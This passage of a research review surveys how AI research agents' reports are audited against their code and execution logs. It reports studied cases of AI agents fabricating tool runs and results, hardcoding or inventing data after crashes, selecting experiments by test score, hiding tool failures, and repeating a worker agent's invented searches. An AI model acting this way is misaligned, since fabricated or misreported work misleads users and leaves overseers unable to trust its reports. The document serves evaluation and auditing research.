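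Goo and colleagues calibrated the checker on QASA, a set of questions about research papers in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. To make unsupported examples, they paired answers with other passages from the same paper. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of these pairs and flagged only about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. They then applied the same threshold to 71 unsupported claims from SciFact, and it caught 37%.

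The QASA examples had been too easy because their passages often had little to do with the claim, and the verifier gave them an average score of 0.20. The SciFact passages were about the right subject but contradicted the claim, and they averaged 0.50, already above the threshold. The ranking argument did not apply because the new citations came from a different population than the calibration set. With a target of 98% instead of 90%, the catch rate on SciFact rose only to 61%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found the same weakness in a related method that filters false claims out of answers. When the calibration claims came from a different model, the share of factual claims could fall below its target.

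Goo and colleagues regard SciFact's contradictions as close to the hardest case, so the catch rate on real reports is probably between 37% and 90%. Catching 90% of the SciFact claims required a threshold of 0.83, which flagged about 46% of the models' citations, so a reviewer relying on the guarantee would still have to check almost half of them.

They recommend labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the system under review and recalculating the threshold from the unsupported ones. If the method itself flagged these citations, they all score at or below the old threshold, so the new threshold can't be higher, and the unsupported citations that the method missed never enter the sample. A random sample avoids this problem, but if 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones requires labeling about 4,000 citations.

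### Are people a sound standard?

All of these corrections and guarantees treat human labels as the truth. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts label claims in deep research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant specialty. The students wrote research questions, chose the reports they felt most confident about checking, and judged a sample of claims from each. The team hid claims with known answers among these. Some were genuine claims that the team had checked carefully, but most were sentences to which it had added an error. For example, it swapped the findings of two cited papers in one sentence and changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300 in another.

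Working without AI assistance, the experts judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained a planted error. Depending on which claims they misjudged, the experts caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors. They therefore missed between a quarter and a half of the errors, even though they knew there were hidden tests and their pay depended on passing them.

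The experts had to decide whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each claim, which is harder than comparing a claim with one passage and could take hours for a difficult claim. Cochran's annotators compared claims with given passages, so the 60.8% doesn't mean they were wrong as often. They agreed on 94 of 100 claims, but that doesn't prove they were right, since two people can overlook the same detail.

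Huang and colleagues respond by allowing the labels to be revised. In their procedure, Audit-then-Score, every claim in the benchmark has a label and a written reason for it. A new verifier, the challenger, judges all the claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit its verdict and evidence. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger. The challenger is then scored against the revised labels. Each revision produces a numbered version of the benchmark, and a score is meaningful only when reported with its version number.

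The experts acted as auditors for three successively stronger AI agents. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. In the first round, the agent was right on about 73% of the claims, so the experts working with it did better than either had done alone. They corrected 22.4% of the labels after seeing a correct answer from the agent, and a wrong answer misled them on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the expert and the agent were both wrong, and the procedure can't correct these errors until a better agent challenges them. The experts also saw the same claims in every round, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

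Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, about two thirds of it for the initial labeling. Each audit round took less time than the one before. Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most of the later auditing. Because the labels could gradually drift toward the agents' habits, the researchers would keep testing accuracy on the hidden claims and bring the experts back once updates had changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

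DeepFact-Eval, the verifier built by the benchmark's developers, reached 83.4% accuracy on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best conventional fact-checker. However, it had been the challenger in the second and third rounds of label revision, so it was partly scored against labels it had helped to revise.

A test on older datasets avoids that overlap and raises doubts about their labels. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of the 188 labels in SciFact, the collection that Goo and colleagues used to measure recall and specificity. In 12 of the 29 cases, the evidence supplied with the claim did not justify the label. One claim, that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, was labeled "supported". The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its estimate for a rare mutation pointed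 to a higher risk. Experts reviewed the other 17 cases without knowing which verdict came from SciFact and which from DeepFact-Eval. They agreed with the label in six cases and with DeepFact-Eval in four, and could not settle the other seven.

Huang and colleagues estimate from these results that the verifier's accuracy on SciFact is 94.7% rather than 84.6%. The estimate treats the verifier as correct on all 12 faulty labels and assumes that it was also correct in 40% of the unsettled cases. The review covered only disagreements, so it could raise the verifier's score but not lower it. Any mistakes that DeepFact-Eval shares with SciFact's labels still count as correct answers.

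## What it means for a claim to match what was executed

The experts who labeled claims for Huang and colleagues could consult literature that existed before the agent started work. When an agent describes its own experiment, the only evidence is the experiment's run record. Claim-execution consistency is the agreement between what a text reports and what this record shows. It depends on four links, any one of which can fail on its own.

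### Four links between a text and its run record

Suppose an autonomous research agent trains two image classifiers, one with an extra filtering step, and writes a paper comparing them. The table shows four versions of the paper, each of which differs from the record in only one place.

| Link | Sentence in the paper | Run record |
|---|---|---|
| Action reported and action logged | "We looked through 50 misclassified images and found no wrong labels." | The agent never opened the misclassified images. |
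| Method described and code run | "The learning rate fell gradually during training." | The code kept the learning rate constant for both classifiers. |
| Number printed and output recorded | "Filtering raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.4%." | Accuracy with filtering was 84.6%. |
| Conclusion and results | "Filtering improves accuracy on every type of image." | Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on night photographs fell. |

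The invented inspection doesn't affect the accuracy figures. The wrong description of the learning rate would mislead anyone trying to repeat the experiment, but both classifiers trained the same way, so the comparison is still valid. The swapped digits exaggerate the gain without changing which classifier did better. The claim about every type of image is wrong even though the paper reports its actions, methods and numbers correctly. A checker that traced every number to a log entry would catch only the swapped digits.

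In practice, models have mixed correct work with unsupported claims. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models a problem about an air pollution plume that required Turner's published coefficients. GPT-5.5 claimed to have used them but calculated with Briggs's coefficients instead. The rest of its solution was correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes an incident in commercial use in which a model combined accurate tables with invented explanations. This is a single case, but checking the numbers would not have exposed the invented explanations.

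Researchers have no common vocabulary for these failures. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses "failure transparency" for honest reporting after a tool fails, which is part of the first link. Ran and colleagues write about models misrepresenting their execution, a phrase that covers both invented actions and misdescribed methods. "Claim-code consistency" and "claim drift" name other overlapping parts. A basic check of the first link needs only a list of what the agent did, but comparing a method with its code and tracing a number to its run each require their own techniques.

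### Actions missing from the log

Ran and colleagues looked for the clearest failure of the first link, in which a model claims to have run a program that it never ran. Their benchmark has 436 textbook calculations in atmospheric science. Models either worked out the answer in prose or returned a Python function, which the researchers' software then executed. The models could not run programs themselves in either mode, so any claim to have done so was false.

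The team searched the responses of eight model configurations for claims that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses. Two automated annotators counted a response as fabricated if it stated as fact that a run had been completed, and as honest if it hedged, stated an intention, worked by hand or only described what the function would return. They agreed on 25 of the 26. The disputed response was counted as honest because it described a plan for a program, and the value it mentioned appeared in the question. Two experts in the field reviewed the ten responses counted as fabricated and confirmed all ten.

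Eight of the ten fabrications came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted for climate questions, and two came from the fairly small Qwen-3.6-27B. The search found none in frontier models. It covered about 21,000 responses if every configuration completed its three runs in both modes. Ten is a lower bound on the number of fabrications because the search recognized only certain wordings and skipped the models' reasoning traces. Ran and colleagues cite a case from an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o claimed to have carried out a Taylor expansion but reached its answer by a rule of thumb. The search could not have caught that claim because it doesn't mention a machine.

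Fabricated tool use can result partly from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 older models had produced wrong results. The share of these runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open model. Among the commercial models, 469 of the runs contained no tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool request and final answer in the same message. The harness processed the final answer first and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained a predicted result instead of a real one. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of its runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call interface. A measured rate of fabricated tool use therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

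Newer models can also invent actions and results. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol records that the model fabricated research results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls but reported quantities of emergency supplies and the ID of a submission that did not exist. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button and then reported seeing a confirmation that never appeared in the tool's output. The agent then actually added events to a calendar, using reservation details it had never seen.

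Comparing a text with a log requires care because the log can mention actions the agent never performed. For example, an agent might run code that prints "Searching the web for recent trials" without searching. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) therefore instructs its judge model to distinguish code that calls a tool from code that only mentions the tool in printed text.

### Claims passed from one agent to another

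In a system with several agents, the agent that writes the final report may repeat another agent's account of work that never happened. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a case while annotating 2,790 logs from deep research agents for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* The logs covered 465 tasks, each attempted by three models in two agent frameworks. The team divided every log into segments with a single purpose, such as a search or a decision. Language models proposed which segments contained harmful errors, and human experts checked the proposals against the full log.

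The task was to find the title of an essay on a 19th-century war. The essay's author had later given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent assigned the search to a worker agent. The worker said it had searched comprehensively and named the historian Alexis Peri as the author of seven matching talks, but the visible log contains no tool calls by the worker. Some of the talks the worker listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the worker's claim and presented further details about Peri's education and the essay's acknowledgments as independently confirmed. Its final report gave the correct title.

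Checking only the answer would have revealed nothing wrong. Many of the models that Wang and colleagues asked to find errors in this log also reported none, possibly because the answer was right. Across the collection, 36.9% of successful runs and 97.3% of failed runs contained at least one harmful error. These figures include all kinds of mistakes, such as misread questions and faulty arithmetic, so they don't measure how often agents invent actions.

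Evaluators also have to consider whether a log is complete. Wang and colleagues note that real logs can have missing records. When a worker claims to have run a search that doesn't appear in the log, the claim is false if the log captures every tool call, but unverifiable if the log might have lost some.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured how much content agents invented throughout the research process, including in the notes and plans they produced before the report. They tested six agents, and for the five commercial ones they reconstructed the process from what the web interface displayed. Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims had no support in the recorded material, and another 7.5% to 21.4% cited a document that did not support them. In the five agents whose plans were visible, 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on something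 the agent had invented earlier.

The test was deliberately hard, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Its 100 questions consisted of 75 that had provoked the most hallucination in two other agents and 25 that the researchers had altered to have no answer. The evaluation compared claims mainly with retrieved documents, which makes it better at detecting invented findings than invented actions. Its propagation rate counts only planned steps, so it would not include cases where a main agent merely repeated a worker's false report. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the process. Checking an agent's early notes may therefore prevent more damage than checking the same number of sentences in its report.

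### Skipped checks and failed tools

An agent can also state a result without performing the one action that would establish it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) studied this with artificial puzzles. The model received a table of five candidates and a rule for choosing one, but a relevant entry was missing. The instructions said that a missing entry was unknown and that the model could look it up with one tool call. In 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%), Qwen3-32B named a candidate as established without looking up the missing entry. Gemma 4, with its own prompt and tool format, called the tool all 512 times.

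Bronder identified these cases without using the hidden entry. A program filled the gap with each permitted value in turn and worked out the correct answer for each. If the answer changed, the model needed the entry, and naming a candidate without it was unsupported. In a separate experiment, 21 of 64 answers were unsupported in this way, and 11 of those 21 happened to be right.

The answers had a fixed format that left no room to describe actions, so the model did not claim to have looked anything up. A checker that only compared reported actions with logged ones would find no mismatch. To catch the error, it would have to identify the actions a claim depends on and check whether the log contains them. In these puzzles, the model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when Bronder supplied an entry that ruled it out, and in none when the reply was the same length but contained no information.

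In other cases, the agent calls the tool but gets nothing usable back. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and made the call fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a lack of permission. By this standard, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest, and the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

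| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Success status, value redacted | 45.3% |
| Success status, value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Success status, value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Success status, requested field missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, no data | 8.1% |
| Success status, reply cut short | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0% |
| Timeout | 0% |

The model reported failures accurately when the tool labeled them as errors. The higher rates may exaggerate the danger, because repeating an unusable value also counts as fabrication. A user would probably notice a problem with "The current balance is #Zx!!", but not with an invented balance of $4,182.30. Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.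 None of the nine agent frameworks they audited had instructions for how the model should handle tool failures.

Sometimes the log leaves out information a reader needs. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared versions of tool outputs with and without relevant disclosures. Agents overclaimed much less when they saw the disclosures, except in one group of tests about where information came from. Models acting as verifiers usually reversed their verdicts when given the fuller output. In one test, the user asks how many documents in an archive date from 1920, and the tool's reply begins by reporting that it found 20. If 20 were the most the tool could return, an answer of 20 would agree with the log but still mislead the user, and a verifier with the same log would have no reason to object.

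### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent can also fail to report an obstacle it ran into, such as a missing file. It is debatable whether this omission is a failure of consistency, since the report contains no false statement about the obstacle.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the change in a company's sales across four regions, and the file for the western region is missing. The agent could write any of these sentences:

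- "Sales rose by 6% in the north, south and east."
- "Sales rose by 6%."
- "Sales rose by 6% across all four regions."

The sentence about three regions matches the record, although a helpful report would also explain why the west is missing. The sentence about all four regions contradicts it. "Sales rose by 6%" is harder to judge because the calculation did produce 6%, but the user will assume that the figure covers the whole company. A reasonable standard, based on the "ordinary listener" in Rashkin and colleagues' test of support, is that an omission makes a claim inconsistent if an ordinary reader would take the claim to mean more than the record shows. "Sales rose by 6%" fails this standard. Other omissions make a report incomplete rather than inconsistent, which can still be serious.

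*Failure-Transparent Agents* requires more broadly that the final response after a blocked task faithfully represent the evidence the agent had. But an agent can disclose a problem and still act wrongly. In one case from *AgentAbstain*, a model accurately told the user that it lacked the word-counting tool the task required, but then continued with the later steps when it should have stopped.

Omissions are also harder to measure than false statements. A checker that extracts claims from a report and looks for their evidence will miss any obstacle the report doesn't mention. To find omissions, it would have to list the missing files, errors and abandoned runs in the log and look for each one in the report. Most of these would not deserve a mention, since agents routinely retry failed searches, and Wang and colleagues did not count such retries as errors in themselves. The evaluator would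 have to judge which obstacles could change how a reader understands the result. Checking for omissions also requires the full log. OpenAI describes monitoring complete records of its agents' work, including their reasoning, in its internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, but a user who receives only the final message doesn't have those records.

### Conclusions that the results contradict

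An agent can run an experiment, describe it correctly and copy every number accurately, then draw a conclusion that its own numbers contradict. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) gives examples from 28 attempts at a physics problem. The agents had to use a simulation of a light detector in ice to find out whether the arrival times of photons (particles of light) could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

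In attempt 19, the instructions included a false hint that this share would be higher for electrons. The agent calculated the share and correctly rejected the hint, as did the other four agents that received it. It then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and argued that geometry alone spreads a muon's photons over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. The agent did not check this explanation against its data as it had checked the hint, and its own table gave a spread of only 6.73 nanoseconds at a distance of ten meters.

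Eulig counted an attempt as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the result held under the conditions the agent presented as evidence, but the explanation contradicted the agent's data or was more general than the data allowed. This happened in four of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight by two Gemini 2.5 models. One Gemini agent predicted that arrival times would always be more spread out for electrons, although its own data showed the reverse at two of the three distances it had tested. The conference listing for *Position* gives four of eight for the Gemini models, but the full paper classifies the fourth separately because its result was wrong. In that attempt, the agent claimed almost complete separation between the particles, but a recalculation from its own run gave a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

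Asking agents to criticize their own conclusions had mixed effects. Under open-ended instructions, three of five Claude attempts had the problem. When the instructions required agents to plan, run, revise and challenge their analysis before concluding, none of the five Claude attempts had it, but both Gemini attempts did. These instructions also fixed the distances to test, which may have helped the Claude agents as much as the self-criticism did.

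Eulig proposes checking an explanation by turning it into a prediction. The evaluator works out what the agent's stated reason implies under conditions the agent did not use to justify it, then compares that prediction with data from those conditions. In attempt 19, the data needed for this check were already in the agent's table. The check exposed four of the seven cases. A failed prediction counts against the explanation, but a correct prediction doesn't prove it.

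The other three cases, all from Claude agents with open-ended instructions, are harder to classify. These agents measured the share of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of each event's total duration. At ten meters, the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. Eulig recalculated the share for the first nanosecond from the same events and got 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals stretched their duration and left most of the light in the first quarter.

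None of the three agents had calculated the figure that contradicted its explanation. The contradiction was in their raw data but not in their reported results, so comparing the conclusion with the results tables could have missed it. Finding the contradiction required someone who already knew which measure to calculate, and for a new discovery there may be no such person.

The study covers one simulation and models that newer ones have since replaced. Eulig classified all the attempts alone and devised the checks afterward, so their success on all seven cases doesn't show how well they would work on new cases. He presents the cases as evidence that the failure occurs, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

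## Auditing papers against their code and experiments

Eulig found the false explanations because he knew which figure to recalculate. Auditing hundreds of papers requires a more general procedure. Auditors usually give a coding agent (a language-model system that can read files and run programs) a paper, its code and any surviving logs, and have it look for disagreements between them. Two studies from 2025 show how much readers miss when they have only the paper.

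### What the paper leaves out

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, a coding agent, run the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, a judge model found that the results came from synthesized or placeholder data. Based on the execution logs, this probably happened because the agent often responded to a crash or missing dependency by generating plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions forbade fabrication.

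Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The judge model found more because it also had the code and logs. But access to the code didn't make judge models reliable on broader questions. Two of them rated papers by AI Scientist v2, a later version of the AI Scientist, and by MLR-Agent, a simple research agent built for the benchmark. One gave AI Scientist v2 an average of 5.0 out of 10 for soundness and MLR-Agent 2.0. The other ranked them the other way, giving AI Scientist v2 2.4 and MLR-Agent 5.6.

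In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave AI research systems an invented task, classifying strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a perfect classifier should have scored only about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.5% once. Its code showed that it had replaced the supplied data with smaller samples or with data it had generated, and its papers did not always mention this. Another system, Agent Laboratory, did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One of those papers reported 66% accuracy, below the 70% limit, so the problem was visible only in the code and logs.

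Luo and colleagues also found a bias toward experiments with high test scores. Both systems have access to test scores when they choose which experiment to pursue or report. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, but never chose it with the original scores. An auditor who reran the chosen experiment could reproduce its number exactly without learning that the system had picked it for its test score.

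To measure how much the logs and code help, they had a judge model look for four problems, including this selection bias and the leakage of test data into training. The judge was right 51% of the time with only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with those files, it flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the problem. Half of the projects in the test were affected. If only one in ten were, more than three quarters of the flags would be false.

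### Reading the code and running it

A static check reads the code without running it. A dynamic check runs the code and compares its output with the paper. Suppose the invented paper on image classifiers reports an accuracy of 84.6% with the filtering step.

| What the code does | Static check | Dynamic check |
|---|---|---|
| Filters the images as described and gets 84.6% | pass | pass |
| Contains the filter but never uses it, and gets 84.6% | fail | pass |
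| Filters the images as described but gets 79.1% | pass | fail |
| Prints "84.6%" without training a classifier | fail | pass |

An auditor usually has to run the code to find out what accuracy a classifier will reach after training on thousands of images, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the program used the method in the paper.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, combine the two checks in a system called ReAgent. ReAgent first turns an audited paper's claims into structured records that list the method, dataset, settings, metric and reported value. It then searches the repository (the code and files released with the paper) for the part that matches each record. At this stage, it looks for problems such as hardcoded results, missing methods, modules the program never uses, and test data that leaks into training.

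Claims that can be checked only by running code go to the dynamic stage. One agent plans the test, and another installs the software, obtains the data and runs the experiment. The second agent may repair a file path but not change the method. ReAgent saves the commands and outputs and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or uses up its budget. It then assigns one of four outcomes: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

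"Blocked" means a missing or unusable file prevented a proper test. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could run only the final evaluation and got 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. Labeling the claim "mismatched" would have counted a score against the report when nobody had been able to test it.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve published machine-learning models. They set aside 92 of its 188 repositories as unverifiable because 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, ten lacked code and three lacked a report. They audited the other 96 by hand, with language models suggesting possible problems, and found static inconsistencies in 28. Dynamic checks reproduced the reported numbers in 33.

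| | Numbers reproduced | Numbers not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No static inconsistency | 25 | 43 |
| Static inconsistency | 8 | 20 |

The code did not fit the claims in eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers, and a purely dynamic audit would have passed all eight. A purely static audit would have passed the 43 repositories in the top right cell, though these are not necessarily wrong, because the cell includes blocked runs as well as mismatches.

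The 28 inconsistent repositories make up 29% of those audited. Across all 188, the share could be from 15% to 64%, depending on how many of the excluded repositories have inconsistencies. The problems also vary in severity. One report credited a drop in error to a technique its code did not use, but six of the 33 problems in the audit's list fall under "others", a category for things like missing dependencies and exposed passwords. These make work harder to reproduce or less secure without contradicting a claim.

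ReAgent's published scores imply that it flagged 39 repositories for static inconsistencies, 23 of them correctly. It missed five inconsistent repositories, but caught seven of the eight that had inconsistencies and still reproduced their papers' numbers. Codex, a general coding agent using the same language model, flagged 66 repositories, 47 of them incorrectly. ReAgent's static verdicts were right for 78% of repositories, but a checker that flagged nothing would have been right for 71%. ReAgent is therefore more useful for choosing which repositories a person should inspect than for deciding which ones have inconsistencies.

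### When a run fails

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) audited 36 papers before their publication at STAI-X 2026. Each paper's authors filled in a checklist stating which results their code could reproduce, how long each run would take and which data were unavailable. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 tables and figures. It recorded separately whether the code ran and whether the authors needed to fix or explain anything.

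The code failed to produce output for 85 of the tables and figures, but the agent judged that 68 of these required no action from the authors. For example, the authors might have already disclosed that the data were private, or the full experiment might have taken too long for the audit. A failed run is therefore weak evidence against a paper. A successful run doesn't clear a paper either, since three of the 48 successful runs required action because their output was incomplete or differed from the paper.

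The checklist also affected what the agent found. One paper instructed auditors to assemble a table from saved results, and the agent did so in all three audits that included the checklist. In an audit with a blank checklist, it instead recalculated the table from the supplied datasets and inspected the code that generated them. The numbers matched, but the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

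Repeating an audit did not always give the same result. Dong and colleagues ran the agent three times with identical materials on 39 tables and figures, and it requested action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39. In the official audit, human reviewers approved 20 requests, and all were eventually closed. All ten teams that received requests reported updating their code. When the agent reassessed one team's revised materials, it wrongly reported a calculation as missing, and a reviewer found it elsewhere in the repository.

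### Checking every reported number

ReAgent's evaluation counts repositories, so one wrong setting weighs as much as a wholly invented experiment. A team with the same lead author as *MLR-Bench* counts individual results instead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, use a coding agent in four stages:

1. **Extraction:** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, along with every figure. Each is a claim.
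2. **Static analysis:** It compares the claims with the code and saved logs, and settles those it can.
3. **Execution:** It runs the relevant code for claims that remain open.
4. **Verdict:** It assigns one of six labels to each claim.

The agent labels a claim "verified" if the code or a run supports it, and "no code files" or "insufficient evidence" if it can't be verified. The other three labels are "data fabrication", if the code uses different data from the paper; "experiment fabrication", if the procedure differs; and "result fabrication", if the reported value differs from the output. When several kinds of fabrication apply, the agent chooses the one that comes earliest in the experiment.

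FabScore checked 6,978 claims from 144 papers. It verified 50.0% of the claims, found 28.8% unverifiable and labeled 21.2% fabricated. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the primary author. FARS, the newest of the three systems, uses several agents to produce short papers on AI research.

| Source | Papers | Verified | Unverifiable | Labeled fabricated | Papers with at least one such label |
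|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix of papers. The rejected conference papers contained a fifth of the claims but half of those labeled fabricated. The accepted papers had a much lower rate, but FabScore could not reach a verdict on more than two thirds of their claims. Of the claims with a verdict, it labeled 37% fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

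Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because of its newer models and more elaborate design, and the AI Scientist because it used fixed datasets and code templates. These explanations are plausible, but the sources differ in too many ways to test them. According to *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system also checks the numbers in its drafts against saved results before it finishes a paper, which is close to what FabScore measures.

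Tang and colleagues gave volunteer reviewers the papers, code and logs from FARS, and the reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (28%). FabScore found fabrications in three of 30 (10%). The two rates don't contradict each other, because the reviewers also looked for invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments, which a paper can have even if it reports its own results accurately.

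AI reviewers at the Agents4Science conference raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 claims that FabScore flagged in the conference's papers. They caught about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications, which were far more common. Most of the reviews that caught anything noticed a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% noticed a mismatch with the code.

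### How many errors FabScore misses

Chen and colleagues report that FabScore's fabrication labels are 98.6% precise. Six AI researchers reviewed the labels in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of 144. They saw FabScore's verdicts and explanations while reviewing, which may have made them more inclined to agree. More importantly, they checked only the claims FabScore flagged, not those it verified or left undecided, so its recall is unknown.

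FabScore can use either Claude Code or Codex as its coding agent, and the study's reviewers checked both on the same papers.

| Coding agent | Claims labeled fabricated | Confirmed by reviewers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 144 | 142 | 98.6% |
| Codex | 337 | 270 | 80.1% |

The 30 papers therefore contained at least 270 confirmed fabrications, and FabScore with Claude Code found 142. If both agents extracted the same claims, its recall was at most 53%, even if Codex missed nothing. That ceiling could be somewhat different because the agents may have divided the results into claims in different ways. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because it wrongly flagged fewer claims. That is a sensible priority when the label is "fabrication", but it means 21.2% probably understates the share of claims with a mismatch.

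### Fabrications and mistakes

FabScore uses "fabrication" for any discrepancy between a paper and its code or results, whatever the cause, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of making something up. Shen and colleagues call similar discrepancies "inconsistencies" and note that they don't necessarily imply malicious intent.

Some of FabScore's cases are clearly fabrication. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method. The paper defined this rate as the share of trials that reached their goal, but the evaluation script set it to 0.85 and added random variation. Another paper claimed an improvement on real datasets, but its repository contained no such comparison, only hard-coded scores and a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration.

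Other cases could be ordinary programming errors. A judge model sorted the flagged claims by cause, and its percentages allow a rough division of all 1,479:

| Cause | Share of claims labeled fabricated |
|---|---|
| Mock data, or simulated or hardcoded values in place of part of the experiment | 40% |
| Wrong formulas, steps that differ from the paper, or bugs | 37% |
| Reported values that conflict with saved logs or results | 12% |
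| Other or unclassified | 11% |

Only the top row fits the ordinary meaning of fabrication well, and even there the number could be a forgotten placeholder. A wrong formula can produce a misleading number without anyone making it up. Conflicts with saved logs are also ambiguous, because a real value reported for the wrong run counts as result fabrication under FabScore's instructions.

The paper and code often aren't enough to determine which of these happened. Execution logs sometimes provide the missing evidence, as in *MLR-Bench*, where they showed that the agent had failed to run an experiment and then generated results. "Mismatch" would be a more accurate name for FabScore's three categories together, with "fabrication" reserved for values that no relevant measurement or calculation produced. The distinction makes little difference to a reader deciding whether to trust a number, but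 it matters to a developer because fixing a formula won't stop an agent from inventing results after a crash.

### Confirmed mismatches and missing records

A rate can also mislead by combining errors with claims that nobody could check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) presents XCIENTIST, a research system that keeps records linking its sources, designs, code and conclusions. The Chain-of-Evidence audit of another system, ScientistOne, has a similar aim. In the XCIENTIST paper, Wang, Li and colleagues define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim the system presents as supported and the evidence assigned to it.

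For example, an agent may plan to add a component to an existing model but end up replacing the whole model. The claim has drifted if the paper still credits the results to the added component, but not if the agent records the change and revises its conclusion.

Wang and colleagues check three links: from the cited evidence to the idea, from the idea to the code, and from the experiment to the conclusion. For each link, they calculate

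claim drift rate = (D + U) / N,

where D is the number of claims with a confirmed mismatch, U is the number of unverifiable claims, and N is the number of claims that need the link.

The audit covered four systems on three tasks: memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks for physics problems. The claim drift rate counts both unverifiable claims and confirmed mismatches, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more confirmed errors. On the memory task, InternAgent-1.5 had a rate of 100% for the link between idea and code because all 16 claims were unverifiable, though none had a confirmed mismatch. XCIENTIST's lowest rate was 3.6%, for conclusions about traffic forecasting, where one of 28 claims had a confirmed mismatch and none was unverifiable.

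The totals across all three tasks and links show how much of the rate comes from missing evidence. The right-hand column adds mismatches that a language model with web access found by searching more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims.

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Claim drift rate | Confirmed after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 8.0% | 4 (1.1%) |
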